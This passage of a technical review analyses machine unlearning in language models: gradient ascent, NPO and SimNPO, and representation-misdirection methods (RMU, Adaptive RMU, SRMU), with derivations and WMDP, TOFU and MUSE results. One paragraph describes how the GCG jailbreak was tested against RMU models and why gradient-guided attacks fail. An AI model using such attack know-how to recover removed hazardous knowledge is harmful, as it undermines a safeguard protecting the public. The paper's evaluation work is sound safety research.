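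The proofs in the first version of the paper cover only pure ascent. A later version adds a lemma and a theorem that extend them to gradient difference.

### What the final normalisation changes

In a transformer, the vector corresponding to $a$ is always bounded because it is the output of the final normalisation layer. Garg and colleagues also cite layer normalisation as a reason to expect bounded activations. For a transformer, the theorem therefore reduces to the claim that if the forget loss diverges, the unembedding matrix or $\gamma$ must grow.

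The theorem does not apply when those output weights stay frozen. The logit gap then has the ceiling described in the previous section, so the loss cannot diverge and the premise of the lemma fails. With the illustrative ceiling of 64 for Llama 3 8B, the loss could not exceed about 76.

Weights inside the blocks can still grow under frozen output weights. The following is a derivation and not a published result. Let the hidden state have length $H$, and let an MLP add a vector of length $c$ at right angles to it, in the direction that best separates a rival from the forget token. If the rest of the hidden state contributes nothing to the gap, and $G$ is the ceiling, then

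$$g = G \, \frac{c}{\sqrt{H^2 + c^2}}$$

With $G = 64$, the gap is 45 at $c = H$, 61 at $c = 3H$ and 63.7 at $c = 10H$. It never reaches the ceiling, so ascent always gains a little by making the MLP's output longer. But the gain shrinks quickly, and a small increase in length at $c = 10H$ raises the gap about a thousand times less than the same increase at $c = 0$. Normalisation thus removes most of the pressure to grow, even though the push on the logits remains at full strength.

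This calculation covers a single MLP just before the final normalisation. In a deep model, the gradient for an early layer passes through all the later ones, so enlarged weights in those layers can multiply it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds another source of growth. It freezes each weight matrix and trains a small addition $AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so it can grow when $B$ does.

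### Growth measured in Phi-1.5

Garg and colleagues tracked these quantities in Phi-1.5, a small language model, while training it for 1,000 steps to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. They used gradient difference with rank-4 LoRA, so $A$ and $B$ have four columns each. They compared their own method, which passes $AB^\top$ through a sine function to keep its entries bounded, with standard LoRA and with FILA, which chooses the starting values of $A$ and $B$ by their importance to the forget set.

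- The gradient norm in the MLP layers reached about $10^5$ with standard LoRA and with FILA, and stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine function.
- The norm of the LoRA weight updates kept rising in the standard runs. The sine version had smaller updates in the early phase and levelled off after about 300 steps.
- The logits drifted with a large spread in the standard runs and stayed close to zero with the sine function.
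- In the MLP layers, a norm rose to 280 times its initial value with LoRA and 245 times with FILA. The attention layers were much steadier, although the gradient norm for their weights still rose from about 15 to 850.
- The growth was worse in deeper layers, above all in their MLPs.

The evidence is stronger for exploding gradients than for exploding weights. Garg and colleagues describe the 280-fold rise as a norm in one place and as gradient explosion in another, so it may not refer to weights. They also trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a hundredfold larger gradient does not produce a hundredfold larger step. At their learning rate of 0.00005, a single entry of $A$ or $B$ moves by about 0.05 at most over 1,000 steps, whether the gradient norm is 10 or 100,000.

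It is also unclear which weights were free to grow. They describe applying LoRA to the MLP and attention layers, which would leave the output weights frozen and the ceiling in place. Yet they also plot the size of updates to the output layer, and a frozen layer would have none. If that layer did train, its growth is a direct instance of their theorem. If it didn't, the large gradients must come from inside the blocks, which the theorem doesn't cover because it is about the last layer.

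Garg and colleagues conclude that the ascent term is the main cause of the growth, because the growth appears even when a retain term is added. That is plausible given the gradient $p - e_y$, but all the runs they plot include ascent. A run with only the retain term would show how much growth ordinary LoRA training causes.

On TOFU, the outcome depends sharply on the size of the forget set, according to scores that Garg and colleagues take from earlier work. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's generated answer and the correct one. Before unlearning, Phi-1.5 scored 0.93 on the forget set and 0.92 on the retain set.

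| Share of authors to forget | Gradient ascent: forget / retain | NPO: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

As the forget set grew, gradient ascent went from having no effect to causing total collapse. A larger forget set means more steps in each pass over the data, so this fits a process that starts slowly on well-memorised text and speeds up until it reaches a steady rate, as in the two-token calculation. Of the six runs, every one that lowered the forget score also lowered the retain score about as much.

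### When the retain term can hold the model back

Under gradient difference, whether the retain term can contain the ascent depends on how much the forget and retain sets share. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) answer this exactly for linear regression with squared loss. They minimise $\mathcal R(\theta) - \rho\,\mathcal F(\theta)$, where $\mathcal R$ is the loss on the retain examples plus a penalty on large weights, $\mathcal F$ is the loss on the forget examples, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the ascent. Both losses are sums divided by $n$, the total number of examples. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the same model as retraining without the forget set.

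They summarise the forget set by a matrix $K_{ff}$, which measures how distinctive the forget examples are once the retain examples have had their say in determining the weights. Write $\lambda$ for its largest eigenvalue (not for the strength of the weight penalty). If $\rho\lambda/n$ is less than 1, training has a definite endpoint, and the retrained model's errors on the forget examples grow by a factor of at most

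$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho\lambda/n}$$

If $\rho\lambda/n$ reaches 1, the minimum disappears and the weights can run away without limit.

Here is a small example of our kind of problem, using their formula with invented figures. Among 100 training examples, one feature appears only twice, once in the retain set and once in the forget set, each time with the value 1. The weight penalty is 0.01, so $\lambda = 50$ and $\lambda/n = 0.5$. Suppose the retrained model's prediction for the forget example is wrong by 0.3.

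| $\rho$ | Amplification | Error on the forget example | Shift in the retain example's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 1.98 | 100 | 30 | 29.7 |
| 2 or more | none | no endpoint | no endpoint |

Small changes in $\rho$ near the threshold have very large effects. The predictions for the two examples move by the same amount because they share one weight, and the single retain example cannot keep that weight from changing.

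The usual way of writing gradient difference makes it hard to see how large $\rho$ is. Maini and colleagues give equal weight to the average loss on each set. Rewriting that objective in the notation of Zhao and colleagues, with $m$ forget examples, gives $\rho = (n-m)/m$. This derivation leaves out the weight penalty. For TOFU, $\rho$ is 9 when forgetting 10% of the authors and 99 when forgetting 1%. In the miniature example it would also be 99, far above the threshold of 2.

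The amplification formula does not carry over directly to language models because cross-entropy behaves differently from squared loss under ascent. The gradient of squared loss grows with the error, so the error grows exponentially. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits approaches a constant size, so logits optimized directly grow at a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear models by approximating them as linear near the retrained model. This approximation is more accurate when a model first moves away from the retrained model than after its logits have grown large.

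*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyzes the same competition when training uses small random batches. Its main theorem gives a condition under which ascent on the forget set outweighs descent on the retain set. The outcome depends on how the two sets interact, their relative sizes and the batch size. Divergence here means that the weights leave the original minimum. They may settle elsewhere, so the condition marks the onset of instability but does not by itself predict unlimited growth.

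### Growth in features

Large weights might be harmless if ascent also led the model to learn the right features. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) studies this in a small network that can classify inputs using either of two features. One is a shortcut, a single number that predicts the label on all the data. The other is a pattern that depends on whether two signs agree, which predicts the label correctly in the retain set and wrongly in the forget set. In the full data the pattern's contributions cancel, so the network learns only the shortcut. After retraining on the retain set alone, the pattern dominates and the shortcut is negligible relative to it. To forget correctly, the original model would therefore have to learn a feature it had not learned before.

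Dolgova and colleagues prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between the two features as retraining. But this can take almost as long as retraining if the shortcut is strong enough or the network's initial weights for the pattern are small enough. Training on randomly relabelled forget examples never reaches that balance.

A short calculation on Dolgova and colleagues' network, separate from their proof, suggests why ascent is slow and how the weights grow. The full model already fits the forget examples well, so the first ascent steps have tiny gradients, as in the two-token calculation. Once the model gets those examples badly wrong, the gradient levels off. The shortcut's weight then changes at a constant speed. The network squares the pattern's weights, which makes their gradients proportional to their size, so they grow exponentially and the pattern overtakes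 the shortcut. Dolgova and colleagues' theorem concerns only the ratio of the two feature strengths, so it allows ascent to match the retrained model's ratio with features of a very different overall size.

Their network has only a handful of weights and no normalisation layer, and gradient ascent in it happens to promote the pattern that retraining would also find. In a language model, the direction of fastest growth on the forget set is not guaranteed to be the one a retrained model would use.

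### How negative preference optimisation slows the growth

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the direction of the ascent gradient for each forget example but multiplies it by a weight. Let $p$ be the probability that the model now gives to the whole forget answer, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability that the original model gave it, and $b$ a positive constant. The objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{b}\right)$$

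and differentiating it gives $w \, \nabla \log p$, with

$$w = \frac{2p^b}{p^b + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^b}$$

At the start $p = p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $w = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As $p$ falls, $w$ falls towards zero. If the loss on the whole answer has risen by $\Delta$ since the start, then $w = 2/(1 + e^{b\Delta})$.

| Rise in the answer's loss, $\Delta$ | Answer's probability relative to the start | $w$ for $b = 1$ | $w$ for $b = 0.1$ |
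|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 50 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | practically 0 | 0.013 |

This weight slows growth in the two-token calculation, which is again an illustration and not a published result. If the reference model ranks the two tokens equally, plain ascent opens a gap of about 2,000 after 1,000 units of time. With NPO, the gap after the same time is about 60 for $b = 0.1$ and about 9 for $b = 1$. Under NPO the gap grows like the logarithm of time, as it does in ordinary training, instead of in proportion to time.

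A logarithm has no upper limit, so NPO slows the growth but does not stop it. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear models by treating NPO's weights as constants. In the miniature regression example with $\rho = 1.8$, an NPO weight of 0.5 would reduce the amplification from 10 to 1.8, but with $\rho$ above 4, training would still have no endpoint. *IMU* (2025) gives upper bounds on how far the weights of a logistic regression can move. The bounds for gradient ascent and NPO both grow in proportion to the number of steps and differ only by a factor that depends on NPO's weights. They do not establish how far the regression weights move in practice under either method.

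Two things weaken the damping effect of $w$. First, $w$ depends on the loss of the whole answer, so a rise of 50 has the same effect whether fifty tokens each contribute 1 or a single token contributes all of it through a logit gap of about 50. Second, AdamW rescales gradients by their recent size, so if $w$ shrinks for all the forget examples together, the steps shrink less than $w$ does. A retain term limits this second effect, because its gradient keeps its size and gradually dominates the running average.

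SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the reference model and divides the answer's log-probability by the number of tokens. In its simplest form, without an added margin, the weight becomes $2/(1 + e^{b\bar\ell})$ divided by the length of the answer, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per token. For a fifty-token answer with $b = 1$, NPO's weight falls to 0.013 once the average loss has risen by 0.1 per token, because the rises add up to 5. The corresponding factor in SimNPO reaches 0.013 only when the average loss is 5, which is a total of 250 for the answer. SimNPO's growth is also logarithmic in the long run, but the loss can rise further before the weight becomes small.

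The TOFU scores above are consistent with NPO delaying collapse. NPO and gradient ascent scored nearly the same when unlearning 1% or 5% of the authors, but at 10% NPO kept about half of its retain score while gradient ascent lost all of it. The delay was not enough on MUSE, a benchmark that includes unlearning BBC news articles. In the scores that Garg and colleagues reproduce for Llama 2 7B, retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 0 after both NPO and gradient ascent.

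These scores measure outputs, not norms. The best evidence about the logits themselves is the earlier-described measurement by Gu and colleagues, who found very large logits after both NPO and gradient ascent. They also asked unlearned models about the painkiller Vioxx, and the NPO model produced abnormal repeated tokens. This would be expected if the logits of a few irrelevant tokens had risen far above the rest. In the same study, models unlearned with the family of methods that includes gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO answered very few general-knowledge questions correctly.

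## How RMU uses a large random activation on purpose

Gradient ascent makes logits and weights grow as a side effect, and nothing in its objective stops the growth. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead trains the model's hidden states on forget text to match a long vector. The developer chooses the vector's length in advance, and the push toward larger activations weakens as the hidden states approach the vector.

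### A loss on one layer's hidden states

Li and colleagues introduced RMU in the same paper as WMDP. Write $h_w(x)$ for a token's hidden state after block $\ell$ in the model under training, and $h_0(x)$ for the same token's hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

$$J_{\mathrm{RMU}}(w) = \mathbb E_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_w(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb E_{x \in R}\, \lVert h_w(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

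where $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set and $\mathbb E$ denotes an average. The vector $u$ is random and has length 1, the steering coefficient $c$ sets the target's length, and $\alpha$ is the retain weight. The forget term reaches zero when every token of forget text has exactly the hidden state $c\,u$. The retain term reaches zero when the hidden states on retain text are the same as before.

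Both terms of the RMU loss use activations at block $\ell$, not probabilities, logits or correct answers. Gradient ascent backpropagates from the forget token's probability through every block, whereas RMU backpropagates from block $\ell$ and doesn't use the later blocks in training. RMU lowers the forget-set likelihood indirectly, because the later blocks receive a vector unlike those they learned to process in pretraining.

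If the forget loss reached zero, every token of every forget text would have the same hidden state after block $\ell$, and the model's answer could no longer depend on which virus a question was about. The later blocks might still store the relevant facts, but their input would contain nothing that could retrieve them. Real training runs stop well before the loss reaches zero, so some of the original hidden state can remain alongside the long vector.

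### One training step

Before training, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and divides the resulting vector by its length to get $u$, which stays fixed during training. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note on a released RMU model, reports two such vectors, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.

Vectors from this procedure point in similar directions because all their entries are positive. By elementary probability, each has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal, and two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other. The biology and cybersecurity vectors are therefore only about 41 degrees apart. Each is still roughly perpendicular to the ordinary hidden state if that state's entries average close to zero.

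A training step then runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text. The biology forget set consists of papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Compute the hidden states after block $\ell$, using the model under training for both batches and the frozen copy for the retain batch.
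3. Compute the two squared distances, multiply the retain distance by $\alpha$ and add them.
4. Update weights in blocks $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ only.
5. Repeat with the other forget domain.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that the released code updates only the MLPs' output weights, which determine what each neuron adds to the hidden state. The input weights, which determine when a neuron activates, stay fixed. Training can therefore make neurons that already respond to hazardous text push the hidden state along $u$, but it cannot create new detectors for such text. The note suggests that RMU repurposes neurons in this way, though its preliminary tests of the idea were inconclusive.

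In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) used $\ell = 7$, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for the chat model Zephyr-7B. They trained for 500 steps with batches of four texts.

A retain weight of 1,200 looks enormous, but a simplified calculation, which is not a published result, shows why RMU can still work. Suppose training adds a multiple $s$ of $u$ to the hidden states on forget text, and a fraction $r$ of that addition leaks into the hidden states on retain text. The part of the loss that depends on $s$ is $(s-c)^2 + \alpha r^2 s^2$, which is smallest at

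$$s = \frac{c}{1 + \alpha r^2}$$

| Leak $r$ into retain text | Length $s$ of the vector on forget text | Length on retain text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With a leak of 1%, the forget text gets nearly the whole vector, but at 10% the retain term almost completely prevents the injection. RMU therefore needs forget and retain texts that activate different neurons in the trained blocks.

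Li and colleagues collected retain sets on general biology and cybersecurity but trained with Wikitext, because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. When Dang and colleagues used the biology and cybersecurity retain sets with their own variant of RMU at layer 7, biology accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%. At layers 6 and 10, the variant lowered biology accuracy to below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. They also found that, on average, 20.8% of the vocabulary in the biology retain set and 27.5% in the cybersecurity retain set occurs in the forget sets.

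### Accuracy before and after

In Dang and colleagues' run, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 28.8%, and on its cybersecurity questions from 43.5% to 28.8%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Three earlier unlearning methods left biology accuracy at 43.8% or higher and lowered MMLU accuracy to between 40.7% and 51.2%, according to scores taken from Li and colleagues.

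A nearly constant hidden state would explain why accuracy ends up close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the state after layer 7 hardly depends on the question, the model will tend to rank the same letter first for every question, and that letter is right about a quarter of the time. This can happen even if the model gives the four letters very different probabilities.

RMU damages subjects close to the forget set more than the MMLU average suggests. Li and colleagues found that accuracy held up on college biology and college computer science but fell greatly on virology and computer security. They attribute this to the use of Wikitext as the retain set, which gives the training little information about which neighbouring subjects to keep. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by 0.23 points for Zephyr-7B and by 0.06 for Yi-34B.

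### Why steered states produce weak predictions

Dang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why RMU models produce nonsense on forget text. They assume (Assumption 1) that unlearning turns the hidden state of every token in a forget text into $c\,u + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small, normally distributed error with the same variance $\eta$ in every coordinate.

Write $g$ for everything the later blocks compute, $W$ for the unembedding matrix and $G$ for the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $c\,u$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a linear approximation gives the logits as

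$$z \approx W g(c\,u) + W G\,\varepsilon$$

A linear function of a normally distributed vector is also normally distributed. In Proposition 1, the logits therefore follow a normal distribution with mean $W g(c\,u)$ and a spread determined by $G$ and $\eta$. The mean is the same for every forget text, so the model's predictions on these texts come from one fixed set of logits plus noise.

The final step of this argument is a proof, but it rests on assumptions and approximations. Dang and colleagues also treat the next token as independent of the earlier ones, which follows only if the hidden states carry no information about the text. The argument therefore depends mainly on what $\varepsilon$ contains. If $\varepsilon$ is random, the model has no information to answer from, but if it contains a shrunken copy of the original hidden state, the logits' variation around their mean is partly signal,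 and the normal distribution describes it badly.

They then suggest, as a heuristic, that a larger $c$ could make the logits more random, because the variance of $c\,u$ grows in proportion to $c^2$. But $u$ is fixed after the initial draw, so that variance describes how much the target would differ between training runs, not how much the logits differ between prompts. Also, in an RMSNorm model, $c\,u + \varepsilon$ normalises to the same vector as $u + \varepsilon/c$, so a larger $c$ makes the next block's normalised input more nearly constant. By this derivation, a larger $c$ should make predictions on forget text more similar across prompts.

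Dang and colleagues' measurements fit uniformity better than growing randomness. They ran the original and unlearned models on WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, generated 30 tokens for each question, and recorded the highest logit at every step. The original model's highest logits varied widely, while the RMU model's were more concentrated, approximately normally distributed and lower on average.

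They read the lower values as lower confidence, which is plausible because adding a long vector to the hidden state shrinks the rest of that state at the next normalisation, and a random direction is unlikely to favour any one token strongly. But the highest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence, because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The entropy or the difference between the top two logits would have been a better test. The comparison by Gu and colleagues described earlier still supports the general picture, since their RMU model had much smaller logits than the models after gradient ascent or NPO.

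Dang and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard jailbreak attack, fails against RMU models. GCG appends tokens to a prompt and uses gradients to decide which to replace. Li and colleagues had tested it on Yi-34B with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. According to Dang and colleagues, if the hidden states are always close to $c\,u$, changing a token hardly changes the loss, so the gradient gives almost no information about which tokens to replace.

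This argument, too, is heuristic. A small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee small derivatives, because a quantity can be small everywhere and still change quickly from one input to the next. The argument also covers only attacks that follow gradients through the unlearned model, so it gives little information about attackers who can edit the hidden state.

### How sensitive each layer is to an added vector

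Dang and colleagues also asked how large $c$ should be at each layer. They added a fixed noise vector $\xi$ to the average hidden state $\hat h$ on forget text and measured the relative change in what later layers compute:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat h + \xi) - g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}$$

A noise sensitivity near zero means that the noise hardly matters. In the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models, noise sensitivity decreased with depth. The researchers conclude that later layers need a larger disturbance for the same effect. Some of the decline may come from the denominator, because hidden states usually get longer with depth, which makes a fixed vector a smaller part of the total. Either way, a steering coefficient that works at layer 7 may be too small at layer 20.

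They then try to derive the best $c$ by minimising the noise sensitivity, with $\xi = c\,u + \varepsilon - \hat h$. After replacing the later layers by a linear map with matrix $J$, they obtain

$$c = \frac{\lVert J(\hat h - \varepsilon)\rVert}{\lVert J u\rVert}\cos\!\big(Ju,\; J(\hat h - \varepsilon)\big)$$

and infer that a larger $c$ goes with closer alignment between the hidden state and $u$. The algebra is correct for a linear map, but it does not yield a coefficient for unlearning. The formula gives the length at which $c\,u$ best imitates $\hat h$ for the later layers. If $\hat h$ is the original hidden state, this is the choice of $c$ that disturbs the model least, which is the opposite of what an unlearning method needs.

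As $c$ increased, the cosine between $u$ and the unlearned model's hidden states on forget text shifted upwards until most values were close to 1. Simple geometry is enough to explain this. If the hidden state consists of $c\,u$ and a perpendicular remainder of length $e$, the cosine is $c/\sqrt{c^2+e^2}$. With a fixed remainder, it rises from 0.71 at $c = e$ to 0.95 at $c = 3e$. Larger coefficients also lowered WMDP accuracy faster and further, but they significantly reduced MMLU accuracy. The leakage calculation predicts this reduction, because the amount that reaches retain text is proportional to $c$.

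### When the target is shorter than the hidden state

With $c$ fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues repeated the training for every target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. In the early layers, the norm of the hidden states on forget text started below 6.5 and rose quickly towards $c$ during training. In the middle and later layers, the norm started above 6.5 and did not change, and the forget loss failed to converge. They conclude that $c$ must exceed the hidden state's norm.

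Long hidden states have been observed to be harder to move, and something other than the loss formula must cause this. The squared distance to $c\,u$ has its minimum at $c\,u$, and its negative gradient points there, whether the hidden state starts out shorter or longer than $c\,u$.

One likely reason is that each block can only add to the hidden state. When the target is much longer than the hidden state, the model can get close to it by adding nearly the same vector to every forget token. Reaching a shorter target also requires canceling the existing hidden state, which differs from token to token, and three blocks with retrained output weights may not be able to do that. The next table shows the result of adding exactly $c\,u$, with $c = 6.5$, to hidden states of three illustrative lengths at right angles to $u$.

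| Original length | Length after adding $c\,u$ | Share of the forget loss removed | Remaining strength of the original signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 82% | 0.42 |
| 6.5 | 9.2 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 10% | 0.95 |

For a hidden state of length 20, adding the entire vector would raise the norm by only 5%. The forget loss would stay at 90% of its starting value, which looks like a failure to converge. The later layers would receive the original signal at 95% of its usual strength, so accuracy would hardly fall. Measuring the norm therefore cannot show whether training in the later layers added the vector or did nothing. The norms may also come from hidden states averaged over all tokens in a text, which are usually shorter than the hidden states of individual tokens.

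### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' remedy is Adaptive RMU, which replaces the fixed length $c$ with a multiple of the original hidden state's length:

$$\text{target} = \beta\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert\,u$$

They tried $\beta = 2$, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original hidden state at every layer. If training only adds the vector, the dilution formula gives an original signal at about 0.20 of its strength at every layer. The method also needs less tuning, because one search over $\beta$ replaces a separate search over $c$ for each layer.

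At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, a few points below RMU on both. It also lowered MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, 1.8 points below RMU. The biology score is not meaningfully below chance, because random guessing on 1,273 questions varies by about 1.2 points.

Adaptive RMU helped more at layers where RMU had failed. Compared with RMU, it lowered average biology accuracy by 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and by 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. For cybersecurity, the reductions were 3.6% and 9.6%. Dang and colleagues' overall figures of 14.3% for biology and 6.6% for cybersecurity are simple averages of the two layer groups, although the first has 8 layers and the second has 21. Weighting by the number of layers gives about 14.9% and 7.9%.

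Results on three other models are less regular. Each cell below shows WMDP biology accuracy and then MMLU accuracy, after Adaptive RMU at the layer named on the left.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 12 | 27.1 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 61.5 | 31.4 / 54.5 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
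| 22 | 53.4 / 59.4 | 59.3 / 61.7 | 52.0 / 58.3 |
| 27 | 39.0 / 59.4 | 70.0 / 62.0 | 63.2 / 58.6 |

Making the target's length proportional to the hidden state's length does not make unlearning reliable at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, unlearning worked at layer 7, nearly failed at layer 12 and worked at layer 17. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy after unlearning was 26.1% at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9. In the last few layers, unlearning failed almost completely in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

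Two features of the method may contribute to the failures in later layers, though Dang and colleagues did not test either. Hidden states have larger norms in later layers, so the target does too, but 500 steps at the same learning rate can move the weights no further than in early layers. Also, apart from its fixed contribution to the logits, a vector added after the last block only scales them all down by the same factor, so the four answer letters keep their ranking.

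Adaptive RMU was also much less selective when the forget set was closer to general knowledge. For Zephyr-7B at layer 7, unlearning economics, law and physics reduced accuracy to 27.0%, 26.4% and 23.8% on the corresponding MMLU questions. On the remaining MMLU subjects, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. Dang and colleagues call this excessive unlearning.

### Variants that change the target

Later methods keep the two-term form of RMU's loss but change the target vector for activations on the forget text. In the table, $H$ is the length of the original hidden state $h_0$. Where the angle between the added vector and $h_0$ matters, we assume they are perpendicular.

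| Method | Target for forget text | Length of the target | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | $c\,u$ | $c$ | Random, fixed |
| Adaptive RMU | $\beta H u$ | $\beta H$ | Random, fixed |
| Random steering vector | $h_0 + c\,v$ | $\sqrt{H^2 + c^2}$ | Original state plus a random vector |
| SRMU | $c_{\mathrm{map}}\,V \odot I$ | Depends on the weights $I$ | Random signs, weighted by coordinate |

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, define a target that adds a random steering vector to the original hidden state, using a unit vector drawn from a normal distribution. Unlike RMU's target, this one contains the whole original hidden state, so even perfect training would leave the information in place.

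They also argue that random disturbances of this kind raise the forget loss. If the added vector is small, with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in each coordinate, then to second order the average loss rises by $\mu/2$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives in each coordinate. This sum is positive if the loss is locally convex. They conclude that RMU and methods like NPO do essentially the same thing, since both raise the loss on forget text.

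The argument is valid for small noise that is redrawn each time, but it does not describe RMU, whose vector is large and the same for every prompt. With a fixed vector, the first-order term in the approximation does not average out and can either raise or lower the loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, change both the direction and the length of RMU's target. Their method, SRMU, gives each coordinate of the target a random sign, from the vector $V$, and an importance weight between 0 and 1, from $I$. In the version that worked best, the weight depends on the ratio of the coordinate's average activation on forget text to that on retain text, so the target's large values fall mainly in coordinates that are more active on forget text. The coefficient $c_{\mathrm{map}}$ sets the overall scale.

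With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU improved only slightly on RMU. It scored 57.1% on MMLU and averaged 27.2% on the two WMDP tests, compared with 56.9% and 28.4% for RMU. Adaptive RMU lowered the WMDP average slightly further, to 26.0%, but scored only 55.0% on MMLU. SRMU's advantage was larger when the retain set came from the same domain as the forget set. All three methods then scored between 51% and 53% on MMLU, while average WMDP accuracy was 37.7% for SRMU, 43.5% for Adaptive RMU and 44.8% for RMU, all well above chance.

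### Length or a consistent direction

According to Dang and colleagues in *Beyond forgetting*, Li and colleagues credited RMU's success to the increased norm of the hidden states, not to any particular direction. The experiments largely support this for forgetting, but only if the direction stays fixed throughout training.

Fixed-length RMU failed at layers where its target, with a length of 6.5, was shorter than the hidden state. Adaptive RMU worked at some of those layers by lengthening the target. In a more extreme test, an ablation study by Chen and colleagues replaced SRMU's target with a vector of zeros.

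| Target for forget text | MMLU accuracy | Average WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.5 | 54.8 |
| Full SRMU | 57.1 | 27.2 |
| Zero vector | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| No importance weights | 51.7 | 25.0 |
| All signs positive | 28.8 | 24.3 |
| All signs negative | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Entries between 0 and 1 | 56.7 | 27.6 |

Training towards zero had almost no effect on either test. Moving an activation partway to zero does little because it changes only the activation's length, and the next normalisation layer undoes that. Moving it partway towards a long target also changes its direction.

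The other rows are harder to interpret. Changing signs does not change the target's length, so the random-sign and all-positive targets are equally long when the coefficient and importance weights are the same. Both produced about the same amount of forgetting, but the all-positive target halved MMLU accuracy. This suggests that direction affects how much general knowledge survives. However, targets with entries between 0 and 1 preserved MMLU accuracy, even though they lie only about 30 degrees from the all-positive target. They are also shorter, by a factor of at least 0.58 on average, so length may account for part of the difference. Comparing targets of equal length would settle this and show how much of SRMU's advantage comes from choosing the right coordinates, because the importance weights also shorten the target.

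The best evidence on consistency is a comparison in *Beyond forgetting*. Dang and colleagues used the same kind of target as the random steering vector, $h_0 + c\,v$, in two runs on Zephyr-7B, one with $v$ drawn once and kept, and one with a new $v$ drawn at every step.

| Training target | MMLU accuracy | WMDP accuracy | Cosine with the original hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.4 | 54.4 | |
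| Fixed vector | 56.4 | 26.5 | 0.11 |
| New vector at every step | 58.2 | 53.1 | 0.98 |

They explain the failure by gradients that cancel out, because successive steps push the hidden states in nearly orthogonal directions. The squared loss gives an exact version of this explanation, derived here. If $v$ has length 1 and its average over draws is zero, then

$$\mathbb E_v \lVert h - (h_0 + c\,v)\rVert^2 = \lVert h - h_0\rVert^2 + c^2$$

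Training can reduce only the distance from the original hidden state, so resampling turns the forget term into another retain term for any value of $c$. This explains the cosine of 0.98.

The cosine in the other run was 0.11. If training only added a vector at right angles to the original hidden state, this cosine equals the dilution factor. The original signal would then remain at about 11% of its former strength, and the added vector would be about nine times as long as the original hidden state.

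The equation also predicts that drawing a new $u$ at every step would be less harmful to Li and colleagues' original recipe. Their vectors have only positive entries, so they do not average to zero. Their average has equal entries and a length of about 0.87, so training would still push the hidden states towards one long fixed vector.

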